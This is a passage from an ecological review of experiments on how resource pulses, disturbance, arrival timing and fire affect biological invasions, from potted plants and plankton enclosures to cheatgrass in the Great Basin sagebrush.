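Experiments with more species have had mixed results. Liu and van Kleunen (2017), in *Responses of common and rare aliens and natives to nutrient availability and fluctuations*, found that foreign plants benefited from a large pulse of nutrients but native plants did not. Liu, Zhang and van Kleunen (2018), in *Increases and fluctuations in nutrient availability do not promote dominance*, tested foreign plants growing among native competitors. According to their data record, they used ten invasive and ten non-invasive foreign species, four native communities and six nutrient treatments. Neither more nutrients nor more variable nutrients made the foreign plants dominant. This experiment tested more species than the knotweed experiment, and it suggests that the knotweed result does not hold for foreign plants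 in general. However, the native species were all common, and common plants may be unusually good at capturing nutrients.

In a wetland experiment published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, Zhang, Yu and Liu introduced five invasive species into 18 combinations of native species and supplied nutrients in four ways: constantly low, constantly high, in one large pulse, or in many small ones. The constantly high supply increased the invaders' share of the biomass, and the single large pulse had a similar effect. Many small pulses reduced their share.

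A large pulse may exceed what the residents can absorb, while small pulses give them time to use each one. This would also reconcile the result with the knotweed experiment, where the repeated pulses varied in size and some may have been large enough to leave a surplus. But invaders in the wetland did just as well when the supply was high and constant. Fluctuation can leave resources unused, and so can a high, steady supply in a young community that cannot yet use everything it receives.

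High nutrients helped invaders most, and small pulses harmed them most, when the invaders were closely related to the native species. Close relatives tend to need similar resources, so they probably compete intensely when those resources are scarce and much less when there is plenty for both. This gives some support to Davis and colleagues' reply to J. D. Thompson.

The largest of these experiments focuses on how fast the residents grow. For *Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader*, Zheng, Burns and colleagues (2020) planted 315 small communities outdoors in Yunnan, in southwest China. The invader was *Chromolaena odorata*, a shrubby plant from tropical America that is now a weed across much of the tropics. Each community had nine *Chromolaena* plants and 16 residents of one, two or four species. In some communities the residents came from Mexico, where *Chromolaena*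 is native, and in others from China, where it is an invader. Earlier work by the same group had found that the Mexican species grow faster.

A third of the communities received no fertiliser, a third received 0.2 grams per plant each month for five months, and the rest received the same total of 1 gram per plant in a single dose in September. With one Chinese resident species, *Chromolaena*'s share of the biomass was about 14% higher under monthly feeding than without fertiliser, and higher still after the single dose. With one Mexican species, monthly feeding instead lowered the invader's share by about 11%, and the single dose lowered it by about 15%. Communities of two resident species showed a similar contrast.

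The same pulse can therefore help or harm an invader, depending on whether the invader or the residents capture the nutrients first. This matches the theory's implication about recapture time, although Zheng and colleagues inferred the residents' speed from earlier measurements and did not track the nutrients. The Mexican and Chinese species may also differ in other ways. For instance, the Mexican plants had evolved alongside *Chromolaena* and might compete better with it for reasons unrelated to growth rate.

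Fertiliser made no clear difference to the invader's share when there were four resident species, whichever country they came from. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a varied community uses a pulse of nutrients more completely. But there were only three combinations of four species from each country, so the result could easily have depended on which species were in them. In the wetland experiment, which also used communities of one, two and four species, the number of native species had no effect on invasion or on the response to nutrients.

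Zheng and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments that went against the theory. Fluctuating water or nutrients did not speed the invasion of the hawkweed *Hieracium pilosella*, and the annual grass *Schismus arabicus* did better with a continuous supply. The pot experiments suggest that a pulse does not reliably favour newcomers. It has to be large for the residents that receive it, and the newcomer has to be quicker than they are.

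### When both sides grow

The results also depend on how researchers measure an invader's success. Davis and colleagues proposed measuring how well newcomers establish or grow, but many pot experiments report the invader's share of total biomass. That share can fall even when the invader grows more, if the residents' biomass increases by a larger proportion.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species*, found that fertiliser reduced invaders' share of the biomass in pots they shared with native plants. In each of 288 pots, they planted one invasive plant in the middle of six native plants, each of a different species. They used nine invasive species across the pots, fertilised half the pots and harvested everything after ten weeks. Fertiliser multiplied the invaders' biomass by about 3.6 and the natives' by about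 6.3, so the invaders' share fell from 58.9% to 45.3%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nutrients strengthen a native community's resistance to invasion. Their data support this if resistance means keeping the invader's share down. By the measure the theory uses, the invaders did much better in fertilised pots, but this is weak support for the theory because almost any plant grows faster with fertiliser and these invaders began as healthy transplants. The single invader in an unfertilised pot also outweighed all six natives together, so the native communities hardly resisted newcomers when nutrients were scarce.

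*Artificial light at night alters the relative dominance of invasive plants* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Fertiliser increased the invaders' biomass and made them more likely to begin reproducing, but the native plants also grew more, and the balance between the two did not clearly shift. Light at night, the other treatment, reduced the invaders' share when nutrients were low and increased it when nutrients were high. *The Composition of Native Plant Species and Nitrogen Availability Jointly Influence* (2026) reports that nitrogen had opposite effects, by different routes, on invasion by the sandbur *Cenchrus spinifex*, a grass. Using path analysis, which divides an association among assumed causes, the researchers estimated a direct effect of −0.50 on invasion and a net effect of +0.86 after adding indirect routes, such as the build-up of nitrogen in the soil. The reliability of the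 net figure depends on the causal diagram they assumed.

The evidence on competition has the same problem with shares. Zheng and colleagues found that *Chromolaena*'s share was lower where resident plants were heavier, and they took this as a sign that competition held it back. But its share is its weight divided by the total weight, which includes the residents. If the residents had doubled in weight without taking anything from *Chromolaena*, its share would still have dropped.

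Foreign plants may gain a clearer advantage when more than one resource increases. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Increases in multiple resources promote competitive ability of naturalized non-native plants*, combined two pot experiments, one in China with eight species and one in Germany with 16. They grew native and foreign plants alone, with another plant of the same species, or with a different species, at low or high levels of nutrients and of light.

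When light and nutrients were both low, the foreign plants produced about 48% more biomass above ground than the natives, but the species varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The difference was still 48% with extra nutrients alone and 69% with extra light alone. It rose to 111% with both, the only treatment in which the foreign plants clearly outgrew the natives. Natives still produced more biomass than their foreign competitors in 38% of the mixed pairs.

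This may help explain why broken turf is so open to newcomers. Killing the plants overhead provides both light and nutrients, whereas fertilising intact turf provides only nutrients. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why earlier pot experiments conflicted. Nutrients gave foreign plants no advantage in an experiment in a dim winter greenhouse, but they did in two experiments done in bright summer conditions.

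However, the averages include plants that grew alone, and the effect of competition did not clearly differ between native and foreign species. Foreign plants may therefore grow better in rich conditions without being better at withstanding neighbours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the foreign plants that became common were mostly those already suited to rich, disturbed ground, or that they have fewer natural enemies in their new home.

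Xu and colleagues used nets, insecticide and fungicide to protect half of their pots, which provides some evidence on whether invaders benefit because insects and fungi mostly attack natives. If they do, protection should reduce the invaders' share of the biomass. Invaders made up 52.6% of the biomass in unprotected pots and 49.6% in protected ones, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

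An invader that uses an opening may make it easier for others to enter. Ecologists call this kind of help between invaders "invasional meltdown". Sun, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing and fluctuating resource availability enhances invasional meltdown*, grew eight foreign and eight native species with increasing numbers of *Conyza canadensis*, an invasive plant in the daisy family. As *Conyza* became denser, it suppressed the natives more and helped the other foreign species more. High and fluctuating nutrients strengthened both effects. Lotka–Volterra models of competition leave out such help, because every species in them harms every other.

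### From planted communities to wild ones

A planted invader has already passed the stage at which most newcomers fail. Xu and colleagues used plants with three leaves and some roots, and Zheng and colleagues transplanted seedlings and watered them daily for the first 15 days. At Cedar Creek, wet and dry spells seem to have acted mainly by changing how many germinating seedlings survived. A pot experiment that begins with healthy transplants cannot detect that effect, so it might show no benefit from a pulse that would have let many more seedlings survive in a field.

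Planting all the species at the same time also removes the residents' head start. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because foreign and native plants often colonise cleared ground together. It is a reasonable model of a new road verge but a poor one of an old meadow. *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata* (2026) reports that arriving late inhibited the same species and that added nitrogen reduced the inhibition.

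Soil microbes can change whether nutrient pulses help invaders. Zhang, van Kleunen and colleagues grew eight invasive species among five native communities, in living or sterilised soil, with low or high levels of nutrients supplied constantly or in pulses. An early version of their paper, *Soil microbes mediate the effects of environmental variability on plant invasion*, reports that in sterilised soil, pulses helped the invaders when nutrients were low and made little difference when they were high. In living soil the pattern was the opposite. Soil in the field is always alive, so results from sterilised pots may be misleading. Living soil also varies from place to place, which could explain some of the disagreement among seemingly similar experiments.

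Most of these experiments are also too short to show whether an invader persists. The plants in the Chinese half of the experiment on nutrients and light competed for about seven weeks, and *Chromolaena* for about six months. Researchers measured growth over part of one generation, but persistence depends on survival and reproduction over many. The experiment on nutrients and light does provide indirect evidence about persistence, since plants produced 16% more biomass beside a different species than beside one of their own. If that held in the wild, an invader would limit its own growth as it became common and would face weaker competition when rare. In coexistence theory, this is a condition under which both species can persist.

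Field experiments could run for longer, but researchers often have to remove the invaders. Kreyling and colleagues pulled theirs up at each count and say they cannot tell whether the plants would have survived in the long run. In Montana, Pearson and colleagues sowed foreign plants and killed them before they could reproduce. Removing the plants is sensible when they are harmful weeds, but it means that both experiments measured whether the plants could enter, not whether they would persist. Researchers can avoid this problem by sowing species that are native to the region but new to the plots. In *Traits linked with species invasiveness and community invasibility vary with time*, Catford, Smith and colleagues used 20 years of data from savannah plots sown with 50 species, most of them of this kind. The traits associated with successful invaders and with communities open to invasion changed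 with the time since sowing, the stage of the invasion and the measure of success.

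## Experiments on when the newcomer arrives

A newcomer benefits from a surplus only if it arrives before the residents have used the surplus up. If an experiment seeds every plot on the same day, researchers can't easily tell how long that takes or how much a newcomer loses by arriving late. A better test is to disturb many similar communities at once, add newcomers to some within days and to others after several weeks, and compare how the newcomers fare.

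### Plankton in a subarctic pond

Celia Symons and Shelley Arnott ran such a test in 2011 on zooplankton, the small drifting animals that graze on algae. For *Timing is everything*, they hung 48 clear plastic enclosures in Golf Lake, a shallow pond near Churchill, Manitoba. They filled each with 157 litres of pond water, filtered out the crustaceans, and restocked it with the pond's own zooplankton at the natural density of about seven animals per litre. They then added nitrogen and phosphorus to a quarter of the enclosures, salt to a quarter, all three to a quarter, and nothing to the rest. Large flocks of snow geese affect tundra ponds in similar ways.

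Each treatment should create a surplus of food. Nutrients raise the supply by feeding the algae, while salt lowers uptake by killing or weakening many of the grazers. Both changes lasted, because the researchers topped up the nutrients every nine days and the salt stayed in the water.

The newcomers came from about 50 ponds and rock pools within four kilometres. Symons and Arnott mixed the animals and added them to a third of the enclosures 5 days after the treatments began, to another third after 14 days, and to the rest after 23 days. Each dose contained about 70 animals, compared with roughly a thousand residents at the start, and included an average of 11 species that the enclosures lacked. The researchers measured the new species' share of the community 28 days after each introduction.

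Newcomers that arrived on day 5 did better with nutrients or salt than in untreated water, and best with both. On day 14, salt still helped them but nutrients alone did not. By day 23 neither treatment made a detectable difference, and newcomers did poorly everywhere. The opening from nutrients therefore closed between days 5 and 14, and the opening from salt closed between days 14 and 23.

The first opening closed while nutrients were still arriving. The number of residents in the fertilised enclosures had risen from each introduction date to the next, and *Daphnia tenebrosa*, a large water flea that multiplies quickly, came to dominate these enclosures. The salty enclosures had fewer animals to begin with, and many of the survivors were copepods, crustaceans with a longer life cycle. Salt also tends to slow reproduction, because animals use energy to maintain their internal salt balance.

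A simple calculation shows how much these differences could matter. If residents multiply at a steady rate until they use the whole supply, the recapture time is

*T* = *D* × log₂(*K* / *R*)

where *R* is the number of residents just after the event, *K* is the number needed to use everything, and *D* is the time they take to double. Suppose that nutrients double *K* and the residents double every six days. The opening then lasts six days. Suppose instead that salt kills three quarters of the residents and the survivors take nine days to double. They need two doublings, so the opening lasts 18 days. The numbers are invented, but they show why killing residents can create a longer opening than feeding them.

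Some of the source ponds were very salty, so some newcomers may have tolerated the salt better than the residents did. Tolerance may have helped the early arrivals, but it cannot explain why the opening closed, because the water was just as salty for the last group of newcomers, which gained nothing from it. The number of arrivals cannot explain it either, since the first and last doses were similar in size (79 and 71 animals on average).

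Symons and Arnott also compared the enclosures on the day the newcomers arrived. They used chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, as a measure of food supply, and the number of resident animals as a measure of uptake, which let them place each community on a version of Davis and colleagues' graph. Resident abundance predicted the newcomers' success (*P* = 0.03). Chlorophyll probably did too, though its *P* value of 0.06 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Early on, the communities most open to newcomers had more algae and fewer grazers than the untreated enclosures.

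Neither the diversity of the residents (*P* = 0.48) nor the number of species (*P* = 0.92) predicted resistance to invasion, probably because communities became harder to invade in different ways. In fertilised water, a single species took over, so the community became less even. In salty water, the number of species the researchers could detect rose as young copepods matured and rare animals became more common.

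Chlorophyll reflects the algae that have not yet been eaten, so it is closer to a measure of surplus food than of supply. On day 14, the fertilised enclosures still had plenty of chlorophyll but were no easier to invade than the untreated ones. Perhaps the newcomers could not eat those algae. Leftover food may also do little for newcomers once the residents heavily outnumber them and can multiply just as fast.

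### Many generations in a flask

A subarctic summer is long enough for only a few generations of most zooplankton. Microbes reproduce much faster, and Lear (2018), in *Linking disturbance and resources to the invasion resistance and diversity of microbial communities*, gives this as one reason to use them, along with tight control of conditions and easy replication. A culture that regrows a hundredfold every day doubles between six and seven times a day, so in a week it goes through about 46 generations, which would take an annual plant 46 years.

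Stevens and Li (2011), in *Fluctuating resource availability increases invasibility in microbial microcosms*, varied when a pulse of food came relative to the invaders' arrival. Invaders performed strongly when the two coincided. But some invaders gained no more from large pulses than from a continuous supply, which matches the mixed results of the pot experiments.

*Community temporal variability increases with fluctuating resource availability* (Li and Stevens, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind on protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms with a nucleus, such as algae and amoebas. Each culture held five species of algae and five of protozoa, and the researchers added four invading species after two weeks. Some cultures received concentrated food over two days, either before, during or after the invaders' arrival. Others received the same total in small daily doses over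 42 days, and a control group received none.

In this paper, the residents' numbers fluctuated more after one large pulse of food than under daily doses, partly because the species rose and fell together instead of offsetting each other. The date of the pulse did not significantly affect these fluctuations. So if invaders benefit from a well-timed pulse, it is probably because they are present to use the food, not because the timing disturbs the residents more. The large fluctuations themselves might also help invaders, since Hu and colleagues found that fluctuating bacterial communities were easier to invade.

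In nature, disturbance often recurs before a community has recovered. In *Disturbance‐mediated invasions are dependent on community resource abundance*, Lear, Padfield and colleagues (2022) tested how the frequency of disturbance affects the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They grew 180 cultures in broth at full strength, a tenth of full strength or a hundredth. They moved 1% of each culture into fresh broth every 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days and discarded the rest. Each disturbance removed 99% of the bacteria and gave the remainder new food, with more food in the stronger broths.

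On days 4, 8 and 12, the researchers added one of two forms of the same species as an invader. One form grows quickly throughout the broth, while the other grows more slowly but builds a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. In full-strength broth, the fast invader did better with more frequent disturbance. In the weakest broth, it did worse with more frequent disturbance, and at medium strength there was no clear effect.

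Lear and colleagues explain this as a balance between growth and death. A population that loses 99% of its members needs between six and seven doublings to recover. It must double about every 3.6 hours if the next loss comes after one day, but has more than 14 hours for each doubling if the next loss comes after four. Rich broth makes fast growth possible, and poor broth presumably doesn't. But the residents suffered the same proportional losses, so the explanation also requires that the invaders recovered less well, perhaps because there were fewer of them.

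Unlike the fast invader, the slow invader did worse in rich broth when disturbance was frequent, probably because disturbance destroyed the mat before it could form properly. When disturbance was rare, the slow invader did much better in rich broth than the fast one. An undisturbed community with plenty of food can therefore be open to a slow newcomer that has its own place to live. In weaker broth, disturbance had no clear effect on the slow invader.

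Dooley, Henry and Bergelson (2024), in *Impact of timing on the invasion of synthetic bacterial communities*, varied when invaders arrived. They assembled 15 communities of 8 to 48 strains of bacteria from the leaves of thale cress, a small weed. They added each of three invaders at the start, after 24 hours, or after seven days, by which time the communities had settled. Every day they moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium. A week after each invasion, they checked whether the invader was still there.

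Only about 24% of the invasions succeeded, and arrival time clearly affected just one invader, *Pseudomonas poae*. It did best when it arrived a day late and worst when it arrived with everyone else. The researchers suggest that at the start it met every strain in the community, including any that could exclude it. A day later, many of those strains had disappeared. The largest community, for instance, had fallen from 48 strains to about 13. The survivors were not yet as efficient at using the food as they would be after a week. The best time to enter was therefore a short period after the first losses and before the residents had fully recovered.

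Dooley and colleagues also came unusually close to measuring unused resources by filtering the bacteria out of each community's medium and testing how well the invaders grew in what was left. The better *P. poae* grew in a community's filtered medium, the more likely it was to invade that community. The other two invaders hardly grew in any of the filtered medium, so the test could not predict their success. But one of them, *Xanthomonas campestris*, was the most successful of the three. It may have used food that the residents would otherwise have taken, or needed something that the test did not provide.

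Some invaders affected the community even though they did not persist. In half of the cases where the invader disappeared, the community also lost at least one resident strain. A brief opening can therefore change a community permanently without adding a species to it.

### A three-week head start

Rooted plants recover more slowly than plankton or bacteria and keep their positions longer. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata*, measured how much of a disadvantage *Chromolaena* has when it arrives after native plants, and how far nitrogen makes up for it. They planted 90 one-square-metre plots in a garden in Guilin, southern China, with 36 seedlings each. In each plot, 29, 15 or 8 of the seedlings were *Chromolaena*, and the rest belonged to seven native species.

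The researchers planted the invader's seedlings 21 days before the natives' in a third of the plots, at the same time in another third, and 21 days after in the rest. They gave half the plots 10 grams of nitrogen in three doses between early July and mid-August, which is close to one projection of the yearly nitrogen fallout from air pollution in Asia in 2030. They harvested everything in early October.

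Without added nitrogen, planting *Chromolaena* after the natives cut its biomass by 75% to 88% compared with planting them at the same time. Late plants also had the least nitrogen in their leaves, which suggests that the natives had already taken much of the nitrogen in the soil, although nobody measured soil nitrogen. Planting *Chromolaena* early clearly increased its biomass only where it was scarce and received no added nitrogen, but there its biomass almost quadrupled.

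Nitrogen increased the biomass of late plants almost fourfold at the two higher densities and about fivefold at the lowest. The values in the table are calculated from the percentage changes that Wei and colleagues report, with the biomass of *Chromolaena* planted without nitrogen at the same time as the natives set to 100.

| *Chromolaena* seedlings out of 36 | Late, no nitrogen | Late, with nitrogen | Same time, with nitrogen |
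|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 25 | 94 | 208 |
| 15 | 12 | 46 | 175 |
| 8 | 14 | 70 | 217 |

How much nitrogen offset the late start depends on which *Chromolaena* density is compared. At the highest density, late plants with nitrogen weighed about as much as punctual plants without it. At medium density they weighed less than half as much, and at the lowest density about 70% as much. The difference at the lowest density was not statistically significant, but with five plots per treatment the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

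But nitrogen that falls on a whole landscape also reaches plants that arrived on time. In plots with nitrogen, arriving late still reduced *Chromolaena*'s biomass by 55% to 74%. Its share of the total biomass fell by 44% to 74%, compared with 77% to 89% without nitrogen. Nitrogen therefore reduced the disadvantage of arriving late but did not remove it. Nitrogen raised the invader's share mainly when the invader arrived late, and made no clear difference to that share when *Chromolaena* arrived first.

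Two features of the design make these figures uncertain. Late plants had three fewer weeks to grow, and no plot contained late *Chromolaena* without natives, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of lost time from that of competition. Wei and colleagues argue that the lost time mattered little because growth had slowed markedly by October. Late plants also received their first nitrogen 19 days after planting, compared with 40 days for the others. If young plants respond more strongly to nitrogen, the earlier dose would exaggerate how much nitrogen helps a late arrival.

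Nitrogen can also make a late start worse for an invader. In a greenhouse experiment from the same group, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Priority Effects Favor Invasive Bidens frondosa over Its Native Congener Bidens biternata*) sowed an invasive North American annual three weeks before, at the same time as, or three weeks after a close relative native to China. Sowing the invader late reduced its biomass by 73% with added nitrogen and by 49% without it, though the 49% reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers think the fertilised native grew faster and shaded the invader, which tolerates low light poorly.

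With nitrogen, late *Bidens frondosa* also put about 8% of its biomass into flowers and fruit, instead of 15%. Combined with the loss of biomass, this leaves about a seventh as much reproductive material as a plant that arrived on time would have had. This is a serious handicap the following season, because the species is an annual and has to grow from seed each year.

A head start helps some species more than others. In the experiment reported in *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits*, the strongest competitors were a mixture of grasses, legumes and other herbs when all the species arrived together. When the species arrived in sequence, the strongest were all legumes, and some late species almost disappeared. How well a species competes when all are planted together may therefore be a poor guide to how well it holds ground it reached first.

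Arriving late also does not always do so much harm in the field. *Germination speed modulates priority effects* describes a sowing experiment at two Swedish sites. The average effect of late sowing stayed around zero throughout at one site but became more harmful over time at the other. The advantage of early sowing generally grew, especially for species that germinate slowly, but for fast-germinating species at one site it had vanished after the first year. A single-season garden experiment could therefore overstate or understate the lasting effect of arrival order.

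### When supply outweighs a head start

At Golf Lake, newcomers that arrived two weeks late gained nothing from nutrients alone, even though nutrients were still being added. In Guilin, nitrogen made up for much of a three-week delay. The results may differ because the resident water fleas at Golf Lake could multiply until their demand matched the supply. The native plants in Guilin could grow larger, but each plot had a fixed number of seedlings and only one season, so extra nitrogen was more likely to remain for a late arrival. The measures also differ, since the pond result is for the newcomers' share and the strongest evidence for an offset in Guilin is for the invader's own weight.

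A resource pulse is most likely to cancel the residents' head start when it exceeds what they can absorb in time and supplies what the newcomer most lacks. It can increase the head start when the residents use it to reproduce, as *Daphnia* did, or to cast more shade, as the native *Bidens* seems to have done. Killing residents gives newcomers more time than adding resources does, at least if the survivors are few and slow to breed. People who sow native seed soon after a fire are trying to fill that gap before an invader arrives.

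These experiments are more useful for showing how the balance works than for predicting how long an opening will last elsewhere. Symons and Arnott covered their enclosures to keep out other colonists and added newcomers to each one only once. In an open pond, newcomers could arrive repeatedly, which would give them more chances to arrive in the right week. Residents could also return from undisturbed water nearby and close the opening sooner. In a patchy field, a seedling might survive in a corner that the residents have not reached, but a well-mixed flask has no such corners.

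Researchers also choose the species and the size of the pulse, and Li and Stevens warn that laboratory pulses may differ greatly from natural ones in kind, size and duration. The routine used to keep bacteria alive can also affect the result. In Dooley and colleagues' experiment, even the settled communities lost 99% of their members and received fresh food every day, so they were stable only in that the same strains recovered each time.

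The number of generations helps only if the researchers follow the invaders for long enough. The experiment in *Disentangling the mechanisms underpinning disturbance-mediated invasion* ended two days after the invaders and extra food were added, and the paper raises the question of whether such populations would last once resources returned to their earlier level. It cites a grassland study by Petryna and colleagues in which disturbance let invaders in, but their populations shrank over time.

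## Evidence from fire

Fire in the American Great Basin provides a much longer record of invasion than the pond, flask and garden experiments. This dry region, mostly in Nevada and western Utah, has cold, wet winters and hot, dry summers. Big sagebrush (*Artemisia tridentata*) grows across much of it, with perennial grasses between the shrubs. Sagebrush country as a whole covers more than 43 million hectares of North America (Larson, Lehnhoff and Rew, 2017, *A warmer and drier climate in the northern sagebrush biome*). In large parts of the Great Basin, cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*), an annual from Eurasia, has replaced the shrubs, often after a fire.

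### What a fire changes

Big sagebrush cannot resprout after a fire, so it has to grow back from seed, mostly from unburned shrubs nearby. Perennial grasses often survive and regrow. A moderate fire therefore removes one of the main users of soil water and leaves the other alive.

Mahood, Balch and colleagues, in *Non-native grass invasion drives biodiversity loss after a single fire*, describe a pulse of water and nutrients after a fire that plants can use in the following autumn and spring. Dead plants draw no water, so more stays in the soil, and burned plant matter releases nutrients. The loss of shrubs also lets in light and warms the ground. Erosion can carry off nitrogen before plants resume growth, so some of the surplus may never reach invading plants.

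Cheatgrass grows early enough to use much of this pulse. Its seed is often already in the soil, and it germinates in autumn (*Plant–Soil Feedbacks May Underlie Competitive Dynamics Between Co‐Occurring Invasive Annual Grasses*), so it can have roots in the ground before many perennials start growing in spring. It grows fast and ripens its seed by early summer, before the worst of the drought.

### Burning, removing residents, or both

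Chambers, Roundy and colleagues (2007), in *What makes great basin sagebrush ecosystems invasible by bromus tectorum?*, tested how much of cheatgrass's success after fire depends on the resident plants that survive. They burned some plots, removed the perennial grasses and other non-woody perennials from others, did both in a third group, and left the rest alone. The main sites were at low, middle and high elevations, between about 1,700 and 2,400 metres, in one mountain range in Nevada and one in Utah.

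*Effects of elevation and selective disturbance on soil climate and vegetation* (Roundy and Chambers, 2021) describes how researchers killed the perennials with herbicide in the spring of 2001. That autumn they burned straw inside a metal ring, 3.4 metres across, placed around a single sagebrush. Each site had three plots for each combination of treatments, and the researchers sowed cheatgrass in part of every plot.

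Removing the perennials increased cheatgrass's biomass and seed production two- to threefold, and burning increased them two- to sixfold. Doing both increased them 10- to 30-fold, whereas the two separate gains added together would have produced only a three- to eightfold increase.

A simple example shows why the combination could have such a large effect. Suppose that shrubs and perennial grasses each take up 45 of the 100 units of water supplied, leaving 10 unused. If one group dies and the other expands its uptake to 70, 30 units go unused, three times as much as before. If both die, all 100 go unused, ten times as much. The surplus after a fire can therefore be small or very large, depending on which residents survive. Consistent with the first case, Chambers and colleagues found that native perennials typically increased after fire on intact sites and limited cheatgrass there.

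The treatments made cheatgrass plants grow bigger and produce more seed, but neither had much effect on how many seedlings emerged or survived. At Cedar Creek, by contrast, extra water seems to have worked mainly by keeping seedlings alive. Seed production is crucial for an annual. Suppose each cheatgrass plant in intact vegetation leaves 0.3 successors. If its seed output triples and seedlings survive as before, it leaves 0.9, and the population still shrinks. With a twentyfold increase, it leaves six, and the population grows quickly.

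The soil measurements only partly support an explanation based on water and nitrogen. Removing the perennials made more water and nitrate available, but burning alone had only minor effects on either, even though it helped cheatgrass at least as much as removal did. Warmer soil, light or other nutrients may account for the difference, and burned plots did have more available phosphorus and potassium.

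High sites had the most soil water and nitrate, yet cheatgrass did poorly there, probably because of the cold. Low sites had less of both, but their soil water varied more from year to year, and cheatgrass generally invaded them more easily when they were moist enough. This fits the prediction that places with fluctuating resources are more open to invasion. However, low sites are also warmer and have fewer perennials. The researchers assigned burning at random but could not do the same with elevation, so the comparison between elevations is observational, even though it comes from an experiment.

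The surplus had mostly disappeared by the third year, when Roundy and Chambers found few differences in soil water between treated and untreated plots. Ten years after the disturbance, cheatgrass cover was low everywhere and close to zero at high elevation. Sagebrush benefited most. Its seedlings had established while water was plentiful and then kept perennial grasses from returning.

Chambers, Board and colleagues (2017), in *Removal of perennial herbaceous species affects response of Cold Desert shrublands*, measured the vegetation after 12 and 13 years. On burned plots, the canopy area of sagebrush was 0.19 square metres where the researchers had left the perennials intact and 0.84 where they had removed them all. The cover of native perennials was still 40% to 62% lower after removal, and annual invasive grasses were denser where more perennials had been removed. A surplus lasting two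 or three years had changed the vegetation for more than a decade, but mostly in favour of a native shrub.

This recovery may be a poor guide to what happens after a wildfire. The plots were about three metres across and stood in living sagebrush, which could supply seed. By contrast, according to The Conversation's *Invasive grasses are fueling wildfires across the US*, the Martin Fire, fuelled by cheatgrass, burned 435,000 acres (about 1,760 square kilometres) of Nevada in July 2018. Fences also kept livestock out of the experiment, and the researchers did not burn the plots again.

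Roundy and Chambers also found that perennial cover was lower where spring soil water varied more between years, and they interpret this as support for the theory of fluctuating resources. The evidence is indirect because they related variability to the cover of resident plants, not to the success of newcomers. The causation could also run the other way, with sparse vegetation making soil water more variable.

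### An invader that makes the next fire likelier

The researchers lit the fire in the experiment, but D'Antonio and Vitousek (1992), in *Biological Invasions by Exotic Grasses, the Grass/Fire Cycle, and Global Change*, proposed that some invading grasses help cause the fires they benefit from. Cheatgrass fills the bare gaps between shrubs with fine fuel that dries quickly, so fires start more easily and spread from shrub to shrub. The fires kill the sagebrush, cheatgrass returns from seed, and within a few seasons there is enough fuel for another fire. Mahood and colleagues point out that cheatgrass does not have to dominate first. Fire spread depends on total plant cover, so the grass only needs to fill enough of the gaps.

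In the theory of unused resources, disturbance normally comes from outside. Invading grasses add a feedback because they can themselves increase disturbance through fire. Mack and D'Antonio (1998) count 14 distinct cases in which invading grasses made fires more frequent or more intense. In at least two, the cycle began without an initial disturbance. An invader that can enter closed vegetation in modest numbers may therefore create a larger opening later.

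The effect on sagebrush depends on how soon the next fire comes. Fire rotation is the time in which fires burn an area equal to the whole landscape. Mahood and colleagues cite estimates of 100 to 342 years for intact Wyoming big sagebrush, the type that grows on low, dry ground. For land dominated by annual plants, they cite an estimate of 78 years and note that the figure may be as low as three to five years in some areas. If fires strike at random and the rotation is *F* years, the chance that a site burns within *t* years is

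1 − e^(−*t*/*F*)

On cooler, wetter sites, sagebrush can mature in as little as 15 years. The chance of a fire in that time is 4% to 14% in intact sagebrush, about 17% with a 78-year rotation, the average for invaded land, and 95% with a five-year rotation. The average risk to a young shrub on invaded land is therefore not much above the high end of the natural range, and the cycle excludes sagebrush most strongly where fires return within a few years. On warm, dry sites, where sagebrush recovers more slowly or not at all, longer intervals can also be too short.

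Fusco, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Invasive grasses increase fire occurrence and frequency across US ecoregions*, looked for the cycle across more than a third of the contiguous United States. For 12 grasses that earlier work had linked to fire, they compared 500-metre squares with abundant invasion to nearby squares without recorded invasion. Between 2000 and 2015, fire was more common in the invaded squares for eight of the species, by 27% to 230%. The largest difference was for Mediterranean grass (*Schismus barbatus*), where 16.5% of invaded squares burned, compared with 5% of the others. For all six species with enough data on repeat fires, fires were more frequent in the invaded squares, by 24% to 150%.

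The grasses had no detectable effect on fire size once the researchers accounted for climate, vegetation and human activity. Fires in cheatgrass were smaller on average than fires nearby, perhaps because firefighters suppress fires near towns, where the grass is also common. Squares invaded by common reed, a wetland species, burned less often, but the difference disappeared after the same adjustments.

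These comparisons are observational, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. People spread the grasses and also start 84% of US wildfires, so a busy road could bring both. Fusco and colleagues tried to account for this by including human activity in their models. But fire also encourages the grasses, and the grass records came from many sources and dates, so some squares may have been invaded because they had burned. Invasion accounted for between 0.08% and 5.9% of the deviance, a measure of variation, in the models. The researchers suggest that poor data may have hidden part of the effect. The results show a regional association consistent with the cycle, but not how much of the invasion the cycle caused.

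The critical review *Research gaps limit understanding of invasion‑fire cycles* (2025) calls for more research on that question and describes the roles of propagule pressure, ignitions, climate and resources as unresolved. Mahood and colleagues note that sagebrush land can turn into annual grassland without burning, so fire cannot fully explain the change.

Mahood and colleagues asked whether the native plants would return if the cycle stopped. They used satellite records to find places in northern Nevada that had burned only once since 1984. In 2017 they surveyed 28 of these, burned between 4 and 32 years earlier, and seven unburned places. Burned plots had fewer shrubs and perennial grasses than unburned ones, and had cheatgrass in every square metre examined. Older burns had no more native diversity or cover of native plant groups than recent ones. Cheatgrass therefore seems able to persist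 for decades without a second fire, probably by competing with native seedlings.

The survey compares different places at one date, so it doesn't show how any single burn changed over time. With so few plots, it could have missed a slow recovery. The less common native shrubs did occur more often in older burns, as did squirreltail, a perennial grass. Annual grasses' share of plant cover did not differ significantly between burned and unburned plots, which suggests that cheatgrass was already widespread and that the fire's clearest effect was to remove cheatgrass's competitors.

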